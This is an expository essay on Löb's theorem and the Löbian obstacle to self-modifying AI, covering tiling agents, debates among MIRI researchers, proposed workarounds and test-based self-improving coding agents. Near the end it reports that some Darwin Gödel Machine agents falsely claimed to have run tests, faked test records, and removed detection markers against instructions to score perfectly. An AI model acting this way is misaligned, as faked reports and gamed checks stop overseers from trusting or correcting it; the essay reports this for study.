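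Schmidhuber's readers also asked what prevents later changes from being destructive. He replied that this is "fully taken care of", because a proof that the first change is useful takes into account all the later changes it leads to. He is right about what the proof has to establish, but this requirement makes the proof much harder to find. If the replacement will also act on proofs, the machine has to prove something about rewrites it cannot yet examine.

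The machine can sometimes avoid this problem. If a replacement does exactly what the present software would do, only sooner, the machine may be able to prove that the replacement is better without knowing whether either is good. This doesn't work for a safety rule, because the rule requires the replacement to be safe, not just safer than the present software.

### Löb's theorem

Gödel had constructed a sentence that means "I am not provable". In 1952, the logician Leon Henkin asked about the opposite sentence, "I am provable". This sentence is true exactly when it is provable, so neither assuming it is true nor assuming it is false leads to an obvious contradiction. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it is provable, and his method gives a much more general result.

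**Löb's theorem.** If a formal system T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.

A good formal system T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only for the statements P that it proves anyway. This is surprising because the sentence seems to mean only that T can be trusted about P, and one would expect a good system to prove that for every P.

For example, let P be "1 = 2". If T is consistent, it cannot prove P, so by Löb's theorem it cannot prove "if T proves 1 = 2, then 1 = 2". Since T can prove that 1 is not 2, that statement is equivalent in T to "T never proves 1 = 2", so T cannot prove this either. No consistent system of this kind can therefore prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

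To prove Löb's theorem, we write □P for the statement "T proves P", and an arrow for "if … then". The proof uses three facts:

- If T proves P, then T proves □P, because T can verify a finite proof step by step.
- T can prove that if □(P → Q) and □P, then □Q, because joining the two proofs gives a proof of Q.
- T can prove □P → □□P, because the reasoning behind the first fact is simple enough for T to carry out.

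Let L be the sentence "if I am provable, then P". In symbols, L is equivalent to □L → P. L can refer to itself using the same quoted-template trick that the earlier program D used to obtain its own text.

Suppose T proves □P → P. T can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose □L. Since L is equivalent to □L → P, it follows that □(□L → P).
2. By the third fact, □□L.
3. By the second fact, lines 1 and 2 give □P.
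4. By our assumption, □P gives P.
5. So if □L, then P. But this is exactly what L says, so T has proved L.
6. By the first fact, T also proves □L.
7. Lines 5 and 6 together give P.

So T proves P, as the theorem states. P can be any statement, because the argument doesn't depend on P's content.

The theorem does not cast doubt on T's proofs. Mathematicians still have good reasons to believe that ordinary arithmetic never proves anything false, but those reasons have to come from outside arithmetic.

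### Why an agent cannot approve its own kind

Consider an agent A₁ that performs an action only when T proves that the action is safe, meaning that H will never appear as a result. A₁ has designed a successor, A₂, which follows the same rule with the same system T but is quicker at finding proofs. To justify building it, A₁ would like to argue:

1. A₂ will perform an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
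2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. So everything A₂ does will be safe, and it is safe to build A₂.

T can prove line 1 from A₂'s code. The difficulty is line 2, which for any particular action has the form "if T proves P, then P", where P is the statement that the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this implication only if it proves P. A₁ could therefore use line 2 only for actions it could prove safe without mentioning A₂'s proofs.

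If T did prove line 2 for every action, the problem would be even worse, because T would be inconsistent. Outputting H is one possible action, so T would prove that it is safe, but T can also prove that it is not.

This difficulty, called the *Löbian obstacle*, arises even if the successor is no smarter than A₁. A₁ faces it with an exact copy of itself, or with a copy that differs only in sorting lists faster. By the same standard, A₁ could not even approve of leaving itself switched on, because what it does tomorrow will also depend on proofs in T.

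A very simple version of A₂ shows the connection with program D. Let A₂ go through all proofs in T and output a symbol whenever it finds a proof that outputting that symbol is safe. If T is consistent, there is no proof that outputting H is safe, so A₂ never outputs H. But T cannot prove this, because proving that there is a false statement it never proves amounts to proving its own consistency. Both programs search for proofs of safety, but D outputs H if it finds a proof that D is safe, while A₂ would output H only if it found a proof that outputting H is safe.

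The critics who cited Rice's theorem had no example like this of a program that a designer might well want but T cannot prove safe.

However, T can prove that A₂ is safe if we add the earlier filter that replaces H with 0, because the proof then depends on the filter, not on whether T is right. Without a similar filter for harm in general, the designer may have to rely on the agent's own judgement about which actions are harmful.

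A₁ could also use a stronger system that proves T's proofs correct. But then A₂'s system is weaker than A₁'s, and each later successor needs a weaker system than its predecessor's.

### Agents that tile

Yudkowsky's 2005 argument that the proofs in a long series do not have independent chances of failure already relied on trusting a formal system T. People can make this argument from outside T, but a problem arises when the AI has to make it inside T to justify its next version.

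By August 2008, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had turned the proof of Löb's theorem into a cartoon so they could see at a glance why the theorem was true. Their main paper on the problem, "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle", followed in 2013. In his announcement of the paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky credits Mihály Bárász and Paul Christiano with helping refine the work at a MIRI workshop in November 2012.

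Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call an agent *tiling* if it will approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which can approve others in turn, like tiles repeating across a floor. They show that the most straightforward way to build such an agent runs into the Löbian obstacle. In their version, the agent needs a proof that an action will achieve its goal, and the difficulty is the same as before, with "achieves the goal" in place of "is safe".

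The paper imposes two conditions that make the problem hard to avoid. First, an agent should be able to approve a successor without knowing exactly what it will do. If A₁ could work out every move A₂ would make, it would have little reason to build A₂. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff name this condition after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write convincingly about characters much cleverer than himself. Second, the agent should treat changing itself like any other action, because it is part of the world it acts on. A designer therefore can't solve the problem by adding a special rule that self-modification is always acceptable.

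Demski points out in *Understanding Trust* that an argument that a good property passes from an agent to its successor must also show that any other properties it relies on are passed on. For example, A₁'s argument assumes that A₂ acts only on proofs. If A₂ could build an A₃ that acted on guesses, the argument would fail one generation later, even if A₂ itself acted only on proofs.

Yudkowsky did not present the paper as a design for a real AI. It uses first-order logic, which has convenient tools for reasoning about proofs but is, he says, a poor fit for most of the real world outside a computer chip. A logical proof stays valid whatever else we learn, so an agent can let an untrusted program suggest ideas and then check the proofs. Checking is less reliable with probabilities, because new evidence can lower them. If the untrusted program chooses which evidence to show, it might report seven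 coin tosses that came up heads and omit thirty that came up tails, and the agent could then be wrong about the coin even if its calculations were correct.

The paper also leaves open what an agent with limited computing power should require of a successor. The agent cannot insist on the best possible successor, because it has no way to find it. If it accepts any successor that is good enough, it may settle for one much worse than it could have built. Yudkowsky also considered Schmidhuber's rule for switching programs but found it "underspecified".

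He defended the simplifications with an analogy to chess. Knowing how to play perfect chess with infinite computing power is a long way from building a good chess computer, but anyone who doesn't know even that is confused about the game. Similarly, he thought that anyone who couldn't solve the simple problems in the paper must be very far from building a stable self-modifying AI.

One commenter objected that there were so many possible models of a self-improving AI, perhaps 10^10, that work on any one of them would almost certainly be irrelevant. He suggested that one might as well model the AI as the Chinese economy, another powerful system that improves itself. Yudkowsky answered that research has to start somewhere, and that a precise model at least lets people say exactly what is wrong with it.

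The number 10^10 is invented, but the commenter has a point. We know perfect play is the right ideal for a chess computer because the rules of chess are fixed, but nobody knew whether an advanced AI would use anything like formal proofs to decide how to change itself. Yudkowsky admitted he could not be certain the analogy held.

### Steinhardt and Fallenstein

Jacob Steinhardt and Benya Fallenstein argued on LessWrong in 2013 about the importance of the Löbian obstacle, which Fallenstein had worked on at MIRI's workshops. Steinhardt, then a graduate student working on AI, doubted that it would matter in practice. He asked why an AI should be so different from people, who reason fairly reliably about how they and others will behave. He also compared MIRI's argument with the claim that the halting problem makes it impossible to analyse programs.

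Fallenstein called this comparison "pretty terrible". Rice's theorem leaves plenty of programs that can be verified, as everyone who knows it well understands. MIRI argued that to approve even a trivial change by appealing to its own future proofs, an agent needs to know that its proof system is sound, and Löb's theorem does rule that out.

Steinhardt then described how an AI might safely replace the routine that chooses its actions. He agreed that judging every conceivable routine would probably be impossible, but the AI picks the new routine, so it can pick one that is easy to judge. It could divide the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups and list which groups might follow which, including any transition it could not rule out. Checking the list is then a simple finite problem.

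For example, suppose the AI controls a boiler. It divides all temperatures into cold, warm and dangerous, and considers a new routine that turns the heat on only when the boiler is cold. If one burst of heat cannot take the boiler from cold to dangerous, then a cold boiler stays cold or becomes warm, and a warm boiler stays warm or becomes cold. The boiler cannot reach a dangerous temperature, so the routine is safe. This proof does not use the principle that T's proofs are always right, so Löb's theorem does not affect it.

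Steinhardt also suggested the more general method of requiring a proof that each change is safe. This would rule out some safe changes, but he did not find the requirement very restrictive.

Fallenstein replied that this was exactly where MIRI's work had started. Steinhardt was confident that his AI would be safe because it would accept only changes with proofs, and because he believed that whatever has a proof is true. Fallenstein thought this was perfectly good reasoning, but the AI would need to use it as well, and the Löbian obstacle prevents that. The problem was not that the method would miss a few safe changes, and the work on the obstacle "has nothing to do with trying to work around undecidability".

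Fallenstein explained why the AI would need it by imagining a long series of AIs, each built by the one before. The people who build the first cannot study the design of the millionth, which will rely on principles they do not understand. They have to argue that the millionth will be safe because the 999,999th builds only safe AIs, which it does because its own builder made only safe ones, and so on back to the first. The first AI is not much smarter than its builders, so it has to argue in the same way.

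This answers Steinhardt's general method but not his boiler example. Whether the obstacle arises depends on what the AIs in the series have in common. If each one keeps a fixed component, such as the filter for H, and we can prove directly that this component prevents harm, then the first AI can approve the whole series without trusting any AI's proofs. If they share only the habit of proving their actions safe before acting, the first AI can show that the habit will continue but not that the actions will be safe.

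Another commenter offered a case between the two. An AI with a robotic arm bakes cakes in a box, which also contains a red button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any plan with a real chance of pressing the button. The AI may also rewrite its own code, subject to the same veto. The commenter asked whether the module would reject a faster sorting routine. It need not if it only has to confirm that the new routine sorts correctly and changes nothing else. But if it has to confirm that the new AI will never press the button, it must predict which plans the new AI's safety module will approve, and so must determine whether a module like itself is reliable.

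Steinhardt's deeper objection was that the argument for studying the obstacle was very abstract. He knew of no concrete example that supported it, and the examples he could think of from AI and program verification counted against it. Fallenstein could give examples of simple logical agents that get stuck, but not of a realistic AI, because nobody knew how to write one. That was a fair answer, though it meant there was no practical evidence that the obstacle mattered.

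They agreed that ordinary human reasoning does not run into Löb's theorem, since people do not make decisions by writing formal proofs in a fixed system. But Fallenstein thought human reasoning was too unreliable for the purpose. He expected that if a computer copy of Steinhardt tried to become superintelligent through billions of small changes to itself while keeping its values, it would either damage itself or, if it was careful, refuse to make most of the changes. Steinhardt thought there was probably a way of reasoning that resembled human reasoning more than formal logic and was still safe enough.

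He had suggested one approach in another discussion. Suppose X measures an AI's health on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means a permanent catastrophe. If every change leaves X at least as high *on average*, then the probability that X never reaches 0 is at least the starting value of X. For example, an AI that starts at 0.99 has at least a 99% chance of never failing, however many changes it makes. This is because the average of X never falls below 0.99 and X is never more than 1, so the probability that X is above 0 must be at least 99%.

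So it is possible to avoid accumulating errors without proving that each change is safe. Fallenstein objected that this mostly restates the aim, because nobody knows what X should measure or how to guarantee the average. Steinhardt replied that restating a problem can suggest ways to solve it, such as allowing an AI to take a risk only if it expects to learn something that will reduce later risks.

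The two did not agree, and Steinhardt left most of the technical points for a conversation with Christiano. Steinhardt had shown that an AI can modify itself safely, at least in simple cases, without meeting the obstacle. Fallenstein had shown that the obstacle is unavoidable for an agent that must trust later agents only because they reason as it does. Neither could show which kind of agent people would build. So far, Steinhardt's doubts about relevance look justified, because today's self-improving coding agents keep changes that do well in tests, without proving anything about their successors. This avoids the Löbian obstacle but doesn't provide the lasting guarantee Yudkowsky was looking for.

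### Was the programme an answer to Rice's theorem?

The reply to Rice's theorem was already available by 2006, when Schmidhuber wrote that his machine would ignore any improvement it could not prove. That reply did not require a new theory of self-trust, so MIRI probably had another reason for studying Löb's theorem than critics' appeals to Rice's theorem and the halting problem, even though the order of events seems to fit and all these results rest on diagonal arguments.

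The two problems also have different solutions. A designer can avoid undecidability by choosing a program that is easier to verify, but the Löbian obstacle remains even if the designer rejects every program that is hard to verify, because an agent that reasons in T cannot approve the obvious successor, one that works in the same way. An agent that finds a way to trust its successors will still fail to recognize some safe programs, as Rice's theorem implies.

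The common story has a little truth in it. Fallenstein admitted to having briefly thought, at MIRI's April 2013 workshop, that getting around undecidability might be a good research direction. A system devised by Christiano had made it seem possible. Christiano soon convinced Fallenstein that it was not, and Fallenstein added that the main work on the Löbian obstacle had never really been about undecidability.

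## Proposed ways past the Löbian obstacle

The simplest way past the Löbian obstacle is to give each successor a weaker formal system than the agent that builds it. The chain of successors then eventually ends, and most later proposals try either to prevent this or to replace proof with a less strict standard.

### Three generations of weaker systems

Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that everything T₀ proves is true, expressed as the axiom "if T₀ proves P, then P" for each statement P. Let T₂ be T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁. None of these systems has an axiom about its own proofs, so Löb's theorem does not make them inconsistent.

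Now consider agents that act only on proofs of safety:

- A₁ uses T₂ and wants to build A₂, which will act only if T₁ proves the action safe. T₂ has an axiom that T₁'s proofs are right, so it proves that A₂ is safe, and A₁ builds it.
- A₂ uses T₁ and wants to build A₃, which uses T₀. The same argument works one level down, so A₂ builds it.
- A₃ uses T₀ and wants to build A₄, a copy of A₃ that sorts lists faster. T₀ has no axiom about its own proofs, so A₃ refuses.

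A₃ can still do anything that T₀ proves safe, but it can't build another agent like itself. A designer who wants a million rewrites could start a million levels up, and the rule that generates the systems is short enough to write down. But the designer has to fix the number of rewrites in advance, and even a trivial change uses up a level. Each agent can also prove fewer statements than its builder. For example, A₁ can prove that T₁ never proves 1 = 2, but A₂ cannot.

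Starting with an infinitely high system delays the end of the sequence of successors but doesn't prevent it. Let T_ω contain all the axioms of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. An agent that uses T_ω can approve a successor that uses Tₙ for any n, such as a billion, but it has to pick some n, and each later successor must use a lower-numbered system. Logicians can continue the series past T_ω by labelling the systems with infinite numbers called ordinals. But every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so the successors eventually run out.

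### A descent that never ends

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two constructions from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's tiling paper that use unusual formal systems. In both, every agent in an infinite sequence can justify activating the next, and no agent's deductive power falls below a level set at the start.

Fallenstein found a neat chain of this kind. It uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and the fact that we can encode proofs as numbers. Let Tₙ now be arithmetic plus this axiom:

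*If n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.*

For any particular n, a machine can check that n does not encode such a proof, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. Consistency is enough for our safety rule, because a consistent system never proves an unsafe program safe. The agent that uses Tₙ can therefore approve one that uses Tₙ₊₁, and so on forever.

It remains to show that these systems are consistent, assuming that ZFC is. Suppose ZFC had a contradiction, encoded by some number k. The axiom of Tₖ would then hold trivially, so Tₖ would be no stronger than arithmetic, and would be consistent. That would make the axiom of Tₖ₋₁ true, so Tₖ₋₁ would be consistent too, and so on down the chain. We can always lengthen a proof, so for every n there would be such a k greater than n. We can formalize this argument in ZFC, so ZFC proves that if it has a contradiction,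 every Tₙ is consistent.

Suppose some Tₙ were inconsistent. ZFC could prove that inconsistency, and from it prove that ZFC is consistent. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency. So if ZFC is consistent, every Tₙ is too.

This is a valid way to avoid the countdown, but it makes the agents' trust in one another depend on an unrelated fact about set theory. The method also covers only prohibitions, such as "never output H". Agents that must eventually do something need to know more than that their successors' systems are consistent.

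### The procrastination paradox

Suppose that a line of agents has the goal that somebody presses a button at least once, at any time. Agent n presses the button at step n unless it finds a proof in Tₙ that a later agent will press it. Suppose also that each system has axioms saying that everything the next one proves is true. Agent n can then reason as follows:

1. Agent n + 1 will either press the button or find a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that a later agent will press it.
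2. If Tₙ₊₁ proves that a later agent will press it, then a later agent will.
3. So agent n + 1 or some later agent will press the button.

This proof is short, so every agent finds it and does not press the button. Because the button is never pressed, every system in the line has proved something false.

The argument resembles a proof by induction without a first case. Each agent correctly shows that the button gets pressed if its successor's proof is right, but no agent ever presses it. The systems may still be consistent, because each proves that some agent presses the button without proving when, but they prove something false about the ordinary whole numbers. Löb's theorem rules out a consistent system that trusts itself completely, and this argument shows that the systems in an endless line, each trusting the next completely, cannot all be right.

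*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) presents the procrastination paradox and the Löbian obstacle as opposite failures of naive designs. An agent subject to the paradox trusts its successors too easily and puts off an important task forever, while an agent facing the obstacle trusts them too little to make useful changes.

A deadline removes the paradox. The agent at the last permitted step can't leave the button to anyone else, so it presses the button, and the earlier agents are right to rely on it. Reducing the value of later presses can have the same effect. Suppose that pressing the button at step t is worth 0.9^t, and each agent must prove that the line will achieve a value of at least 0.5. Since 0.9^6 is about 0.53 and 0.9^7 is about 0.48, some agent has to press the button by step 6. But this works only for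 goals that lose value over time. A designer who thinks a good future is worth as much in a million years as it is now would have to give the agent a goal different from their own.

### Counting down from an unknown number

Fallenstein's *parametric polymorphism* lets all the agents use the same formal system. It adds a symbol κ (kappa) to arithmetic, which stands for some whole number that the axioms don't specify. Call the result Tκ. For every statement P about κ, it has this axiom:

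*If κ is greater than 0 and Tκ proves P(κ), then P(κ − 1) is true.*

These axioms are true for every value of κ, by induction. They are vacuously true when κ is 0. If they are all true when κ is n, then everything Tκ proves is true when κ is n, so the axioms are true when κ is n + 1.

The agents accept an action if Tκ proves that H will not appear in the next κ steps. Suppose A₁ considers building A₂, which follows the same rule and will take over after one step. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, A₂ will act only if Tκ proves that H will not appear for κ steps, and the axiom then implies that H will not appear for κ − 1 steps. Adding the one step before A₂ takes over gives κ steps, so A₁ can approve A₂. A₂ can approve A₃ in the same way, and no agent has a weaker system than its builder.

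The proof works for every value of κ, so we can conclude from outside that H will never appear. The agents can't conclude this themselves, because they know only about the next κ steps. They also can't delegate an open-ended task. If Tκ proves "somebody will press the button", the axiom guarantees this only if κ > 0, and no agent can rule out κ = 0. An agent therefore has to press the button itself, which avoids procrastination but also prevents it from leaving the job to a perfectly reliable successor.

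Agents that work at the same time have a related difficulty. If one tells another that an action is provably safe for κ steps, the axiom lets the second agent conclude only that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps, which is less than the second agent requires.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* suggests a more restrictive arrangement, in which the second agent may reason about actions but not take them. The first agent then only has to trust the second's judgement that a particular action meets the rules, instead of giving it general permission to act. A self-modifying AI, for example, might be allowed to replace the part of its source code that searches for plans but not the part that approves them. This is a sensible engineering restriction, but it prevents the AI from improving the approval code, which is the part we would most want it to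 get right.

Another option is to change the rules of reasoning. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief satisfy the same three conditions that the proof of Löb's theorem requires of provability, and so become inconsistent once they contain self-referential sentences. It presents two replacements that avoid the problem. Any such logic must give up at least one of the conditions, so an agent using it loses some inference that people usually take for granted.

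### Probabilities instead of proofs

In 2013, Christiano proposed that an agent could assign probabilities to statements about its own beliefs and be almost exactly right. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents the result, by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász, as a loophole in a 1936 theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski. Tarski proved that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences, but the four researchers showed that such a language can describe its own probabilities.

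Let P(φ) be the probability that the system assigns to a sentence φ. Their principle is:

*If P(φ) is strictly between a and b, then the system is certain that P(φ) is strictly between a and b.*

The numbers a and b can be as close together as we like, so the system can know its own probabilities to any accuracy short of perfection. Yudkowsky's announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, shows why that small gap matters with the sentence "You assign this sentence a probability less than 30%," where "you" is the system. If the system assigns it 29%, the sentence is true and the system should believe it. If the system assigns it exactly 30% and knows this, the sentence is false and the system should reject it. Under the new principle, the system assigns it 30% but cannot tell whether its probability is slightly below 30%. It gives that possibility a probability of 30%, which is consistent,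 and is still certain that the probability is between 29.99% and 30.01%.

The researchers used a fixed-point theorem to prove that such an assignment exists, but the theorem gives no method for finding it. No program can calculate the assignment to arbitrary accuracy. It must give probability 1 to everything that arithmetic proves and 0 to everything it refutes, so a program that could calculate it to within a quarter could sort sentences into two piles, with all the provable ones in the first and all the refutable ones in the second. A program E could then sort the sentence "E prints 1" by this method, and print 0 if it lands in the first pile and 1 if it lands in the second. Arithmetic can prove what E prints, so the sentence would always land in the wrong pile, which means no program can sort sentences this way.

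The theory also didn't say how an agent should act. One reader imagined an agent choosing between option B, which pays 5, and A, which pays 10 if a certain self-referential sentence is false and nothing if it is true. The agent gives the sentence a probability of 10%, so A has an expected payoff of 9 and the agent should take it. But the theory apparently allows the agent to be certain that it will take B and to believe that if it took A, the sentence would probably be true. It then takes B, so it never finds out that its belief about A was unreasonable.

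Yudkowsky wrote in the announcement that the obstacle was not resolved, and that resolving it would require a computable version of the result and a worked example of an agent using that version to modify itself. A year later, Fallenstein showed that the procrastination paradox also has a probabilistic version. The announced result removed one reason to think that accurate self-knowledge was impossible, but it did not provide a program that could be run.

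### Logical induction

MIRI's *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable method for assigning a probability to every statement of arithmetic and continually revising it. These include statements about the results of long computations and about the method's own probabilities.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) compares the method to a stock market. Every sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price on day n is the algorithm's probability for the sentence that day. The algorithm is a *logical inductor* if, roughly, no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time and risks only a finite amount can make unlimited profits from these prices. To achieve this, the algorithm simulates more and more possible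 traders and sets prices that they cannot easily exploit.

Logical inductors come to trust their own later beliefs. In symbols, for a sentence φ, a probability p and some later day f(n), the property is approximately:

*Pₙ(φ, given that P_f(n)(φ) is greater than p) ≥ p*

So, conditional on later giving φ a probability above 70%, the inductor gives φ a probability of at least about 70% now. This holds for any list of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … that a fast program can produce, and any shortfall for φₙ shrinks towards zero as n grows.

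A trading example shows why. Suppose share X pays $1 if the price of φ tomorrow is above 70 cents, and share Y pays $1 if that happens and φ is also true. Today X costs 40 cents and Y costs 20 cents. These prices imply that φ is only 50% likely in the cases where tomorrow's price will be above 70 cents. A trader can sell seven tenths of an X for 28 cents and buy one Y for 20, keeping 8 cents. If tomorrow's price is not above 70 cents, both shares are worthless and the trader still has the 8 cents. If it is above 70 cents, Y is worth the same as φ, so the trader can sell it for more than the 70 cents owed on X. If the market kept mispricing the shares this way, the trader would make unlimited profits, so a logical inductor must eventually stop doing so.

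A logical inductor avoids Löb's theorem because it comes to expect its later beliefs to be well founded without ever proving that they are right. Similarly, an inductor that learns from proofs in arithmetic becomes nearly certain that no proof of a contradiction in arithmetic is shorter than a million symbols, or than any other limit we can calculate, but it never becomes fully certain that arithmetic is consistent.

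Self-trust in this sense is still much less than an agent needs to approve a successor. It is guaranteed only in the long run, not on any particular day, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. Self-trust also covers only later prices from the same algorithm, whereas an agent that redesigns itself has to judge a different one. Finally, a logical inductor produces only beliefs, so an account of how an agent should act on them is still needed.

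### Trust in a proof assistant

In 2015, Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a form of the descending chain in HOL4, a program that helps people write proofs and checks them. They showed how to make HOL4 prove statements of the form "if P is provable, then P". HOL4 could not do this for its own full system without becoming inconsistent, so they added an axiom that certain enormous infinite sets exist. With this axiom, HOL4 could construct a mathematical model of its original logic, in which everything that logic proves is true. They then showed how to convert a statement about the model into the same statement in HOL4 itself.

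The extended system therefore trusts the original one, as T₁ trusts T₀. With an infinite series of such axioms, they could also implement a technique they called model polymorphism, which is related to the κ method. This showed that the logic of self-trust could work in a real proof assistant, but they did not build an agent that used it to choose a successor. In *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019), Kumar, by then a safety researcher at DeepMind, says that what counts as safe depends on the values of an AI's users. Technical work on the proofs can mostly leave that question aside.

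*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a system that comes closer to a program that needs a proof to modify itself. The system is a tower of interpreters, in which each level determines how the level below it runs. A program can change the rules at the level above, but only with a proof that the proof assistant Lean accepts. The changes can come from a person, a search procedure or a language model, because the system relies only on the small *gate* that checks the proofs.

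For example, one change makes a number multiply its arguments when a program uses it as a function, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24. The gate accepts this change because there is a proof that it adds new behaviour without altering the old, so (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The gate rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists.

Amin's system avoids the Löbian obstacle for ordinary changes because each proof concerns the change itself, like Steinhardt's proof about the boiler, rather than whether the changed program will make good use of proofs. Programs can also change the gate, but the request must pass through another gate one level up. This brings back the problem of who checks the top level, and Amin lists the theory of such repeated reflection as an open question.

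### From research agenda to a few researchers

After the tiling paper, MIRI made trust in successors one of the main topics of its technical research agenda. It called the topic *Vingean reflection*, again after Vernor Vinge. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares describe the aim as making sure that an agent reasons reliably about its future versions, even if they are far more intelligent than it is.

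*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Demski and Garrabrant, treats tiling as part of a wider problem called *robust delegation*, in which an agent builds a more capable successor and wants it to keep helping with the agent's goals. People trying to build a trustworthy AI have the same problem. An agent may not fully understand its own goals, so a formal proof that its successor shares them would not fully solve the problem.

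MIRI gradually gave this work less priority. In 2018 it announced new lines of research that it would mostly keep private, and in early 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. In August 2024 Demski announced, in a post on *tiling agents*, that he was leaving MIRI and looking for funding. Lectures on the subject followed in January 2025.

In *Seeking Collaborators*, posted in November 2024, Demski says self-trust is the bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modification. He also wants to know when people can justifiably trust an AI, and when an AI will let people make their own decisions.

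Demski published first results with Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport in March 2025. Their agents maximise expected utility instead of looking for proofs, and use *updateless decision theory*, which chooses the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would be in. The theorems give conditions under which such an agent has no preference for modifying itself.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its actions for every possible situation at the start. It is easy to prove that such an agent has nothing to gain from rewriting itself, provided that its rewards depend on what it does and not on how it thinks. But the agent has already made all its decisions, so it never has to trust a later self to think of something new.

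Another version decides each case as it arises, which is more realistic but can lead to coordination failures. Suppose you offer an agent a choice between a red and a green button twice, and erase its memory of the first choice in between. You pay it $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that it chooses red on the other occasion, red is worth $4 and green only $2. It may therefore choose red twice, and it would have reason to rewrite itself to choose green. A theorem that such agents do not rewrite themselves has to assume that problems like this do not occur.

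In the most interesting theorem, the agent knows only that its later choices will follow the same decision rule, not what they will be. But the theorem assumes that each self-modification changes a single decision and leads to no further ones, so it has little bearing on an AI that redesigns itself many times. It also assumes that the agent estimates the value of its best later action to be at least as high as it would if it already knew which action that was. Demski compares this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

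*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens this last assumption by allowing the agent's estimates to fall short, as long as the average shortfall tends to zero as it learns. This is more plausible for a real learner, but the average can tend to zero even if the agent never stops making mistakes. If it makes a mistake of size 1 at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the average over a million steps is only 0.001. Any one of these rare mistakes could still permanently damage the agent's goals.

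Demski hopes to use logical induction to model agents that have not yet worked out all the consequences of what they know. But a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so an updateless agent would be bound by commitments it made before it had thought properly. According to *Abram Demski*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, his current project uses one inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent AI progress, and aims to work out when one should trust the other. In another version of the profile, Demski writes that if this research goes well, it would produce useful advice for AI engineering, including work on language models. So far, none of these theorems applies to language models.

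### Testing successors

While this theory developed slowly, other researchers built self-improving programs that do not prove anything. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) takes its name from Schmidhuber's design but replaces the proof of usefulness with tests. It works on coding agents, which combine a language model with ordinary code that lets the model read files, edit them and run commands. It keeps an archive of these agents and repeats the following steps:

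1. Choose a parent from the archive.
2. Have the parent modify its own code to make a new agent.
3. Test the new agent on programming problems.
4. Add it to the archive if it still works as a coding agent, and otherwise discard it.

The archive also keeps agents that are not the best so far, because a mediocre agent may have excellent descendants. The language model stays the same, so all the improvement comes from changes to the code around it.

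After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems it was tested on from SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, while the original agent solved 20%. On Polyglot, which tests programming in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The search used the same benchmarks to choose which agents to develop, so the figures may overstate the general improvement. But the improved agents also did better when the researchers gave them different language models, which suggests that much of the gain was real.

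The researchers also reported that some agents claimed to have run software tests when they had not, and wrote fake records of the results. When the researchers set the system the task of reducing this behaviour, one agent achieved a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect it, despite being told not to change them. The score showed only an improvement, so the researchers found this by reading the agent's code.

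The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change how it maintained its archive or selected parents, but more recent systems let agents change more of the process. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents, a 2026 successor by some of the same researchers, can also edit the procedure that produces the modifications, and has improved its performance in several fields. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) has agents share experience to improve as a group. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a problem, and notes that the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by how well all its descendants perform. The benchmark scores of all these systems measure ability, which is easier to test than whether an agent has kept its goals.

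### Does safe self-improvement need proof?

Some doubt that proofs would make an AI much safer anyway. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that an agent's proofs about the world are no more reliable than a statistical calculation, because they depend on arbitrary assumptions about how likely different worlds are and how reliable the agent's memory is. It also points out that AI had recently succeeded by moving away from logic towards statistical learning.

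This is a good objection to proofs that an action will turn out well, but a much weaker one to a proof that a new sorting routine gives the same results as the old one. The second proof is pure mathematics, and the book accepts that agents can prove mathematical statements without relying on observations. The Löbian obstacle is also purely mathematical, so an agent would not learn anything about the world from a solution to it.

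*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also gives up on exact self-verification and settles for approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. But it argues that testing alone will not be enough, because a system's picture of itself is too rough to predict how it will behave after a change, and so loops of trial and error eventually stall. According to the paper, such systems lack an accurate account of how they process information, make errors and respond to their own modifications.

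The usual reply to the sceptics is the earlier argument that small chances of error accumulate over many rewrites and tests are too weak to rule them out. An archive of earlier versions helps because people can go back to an undamaged one, but only if they notice the damage.

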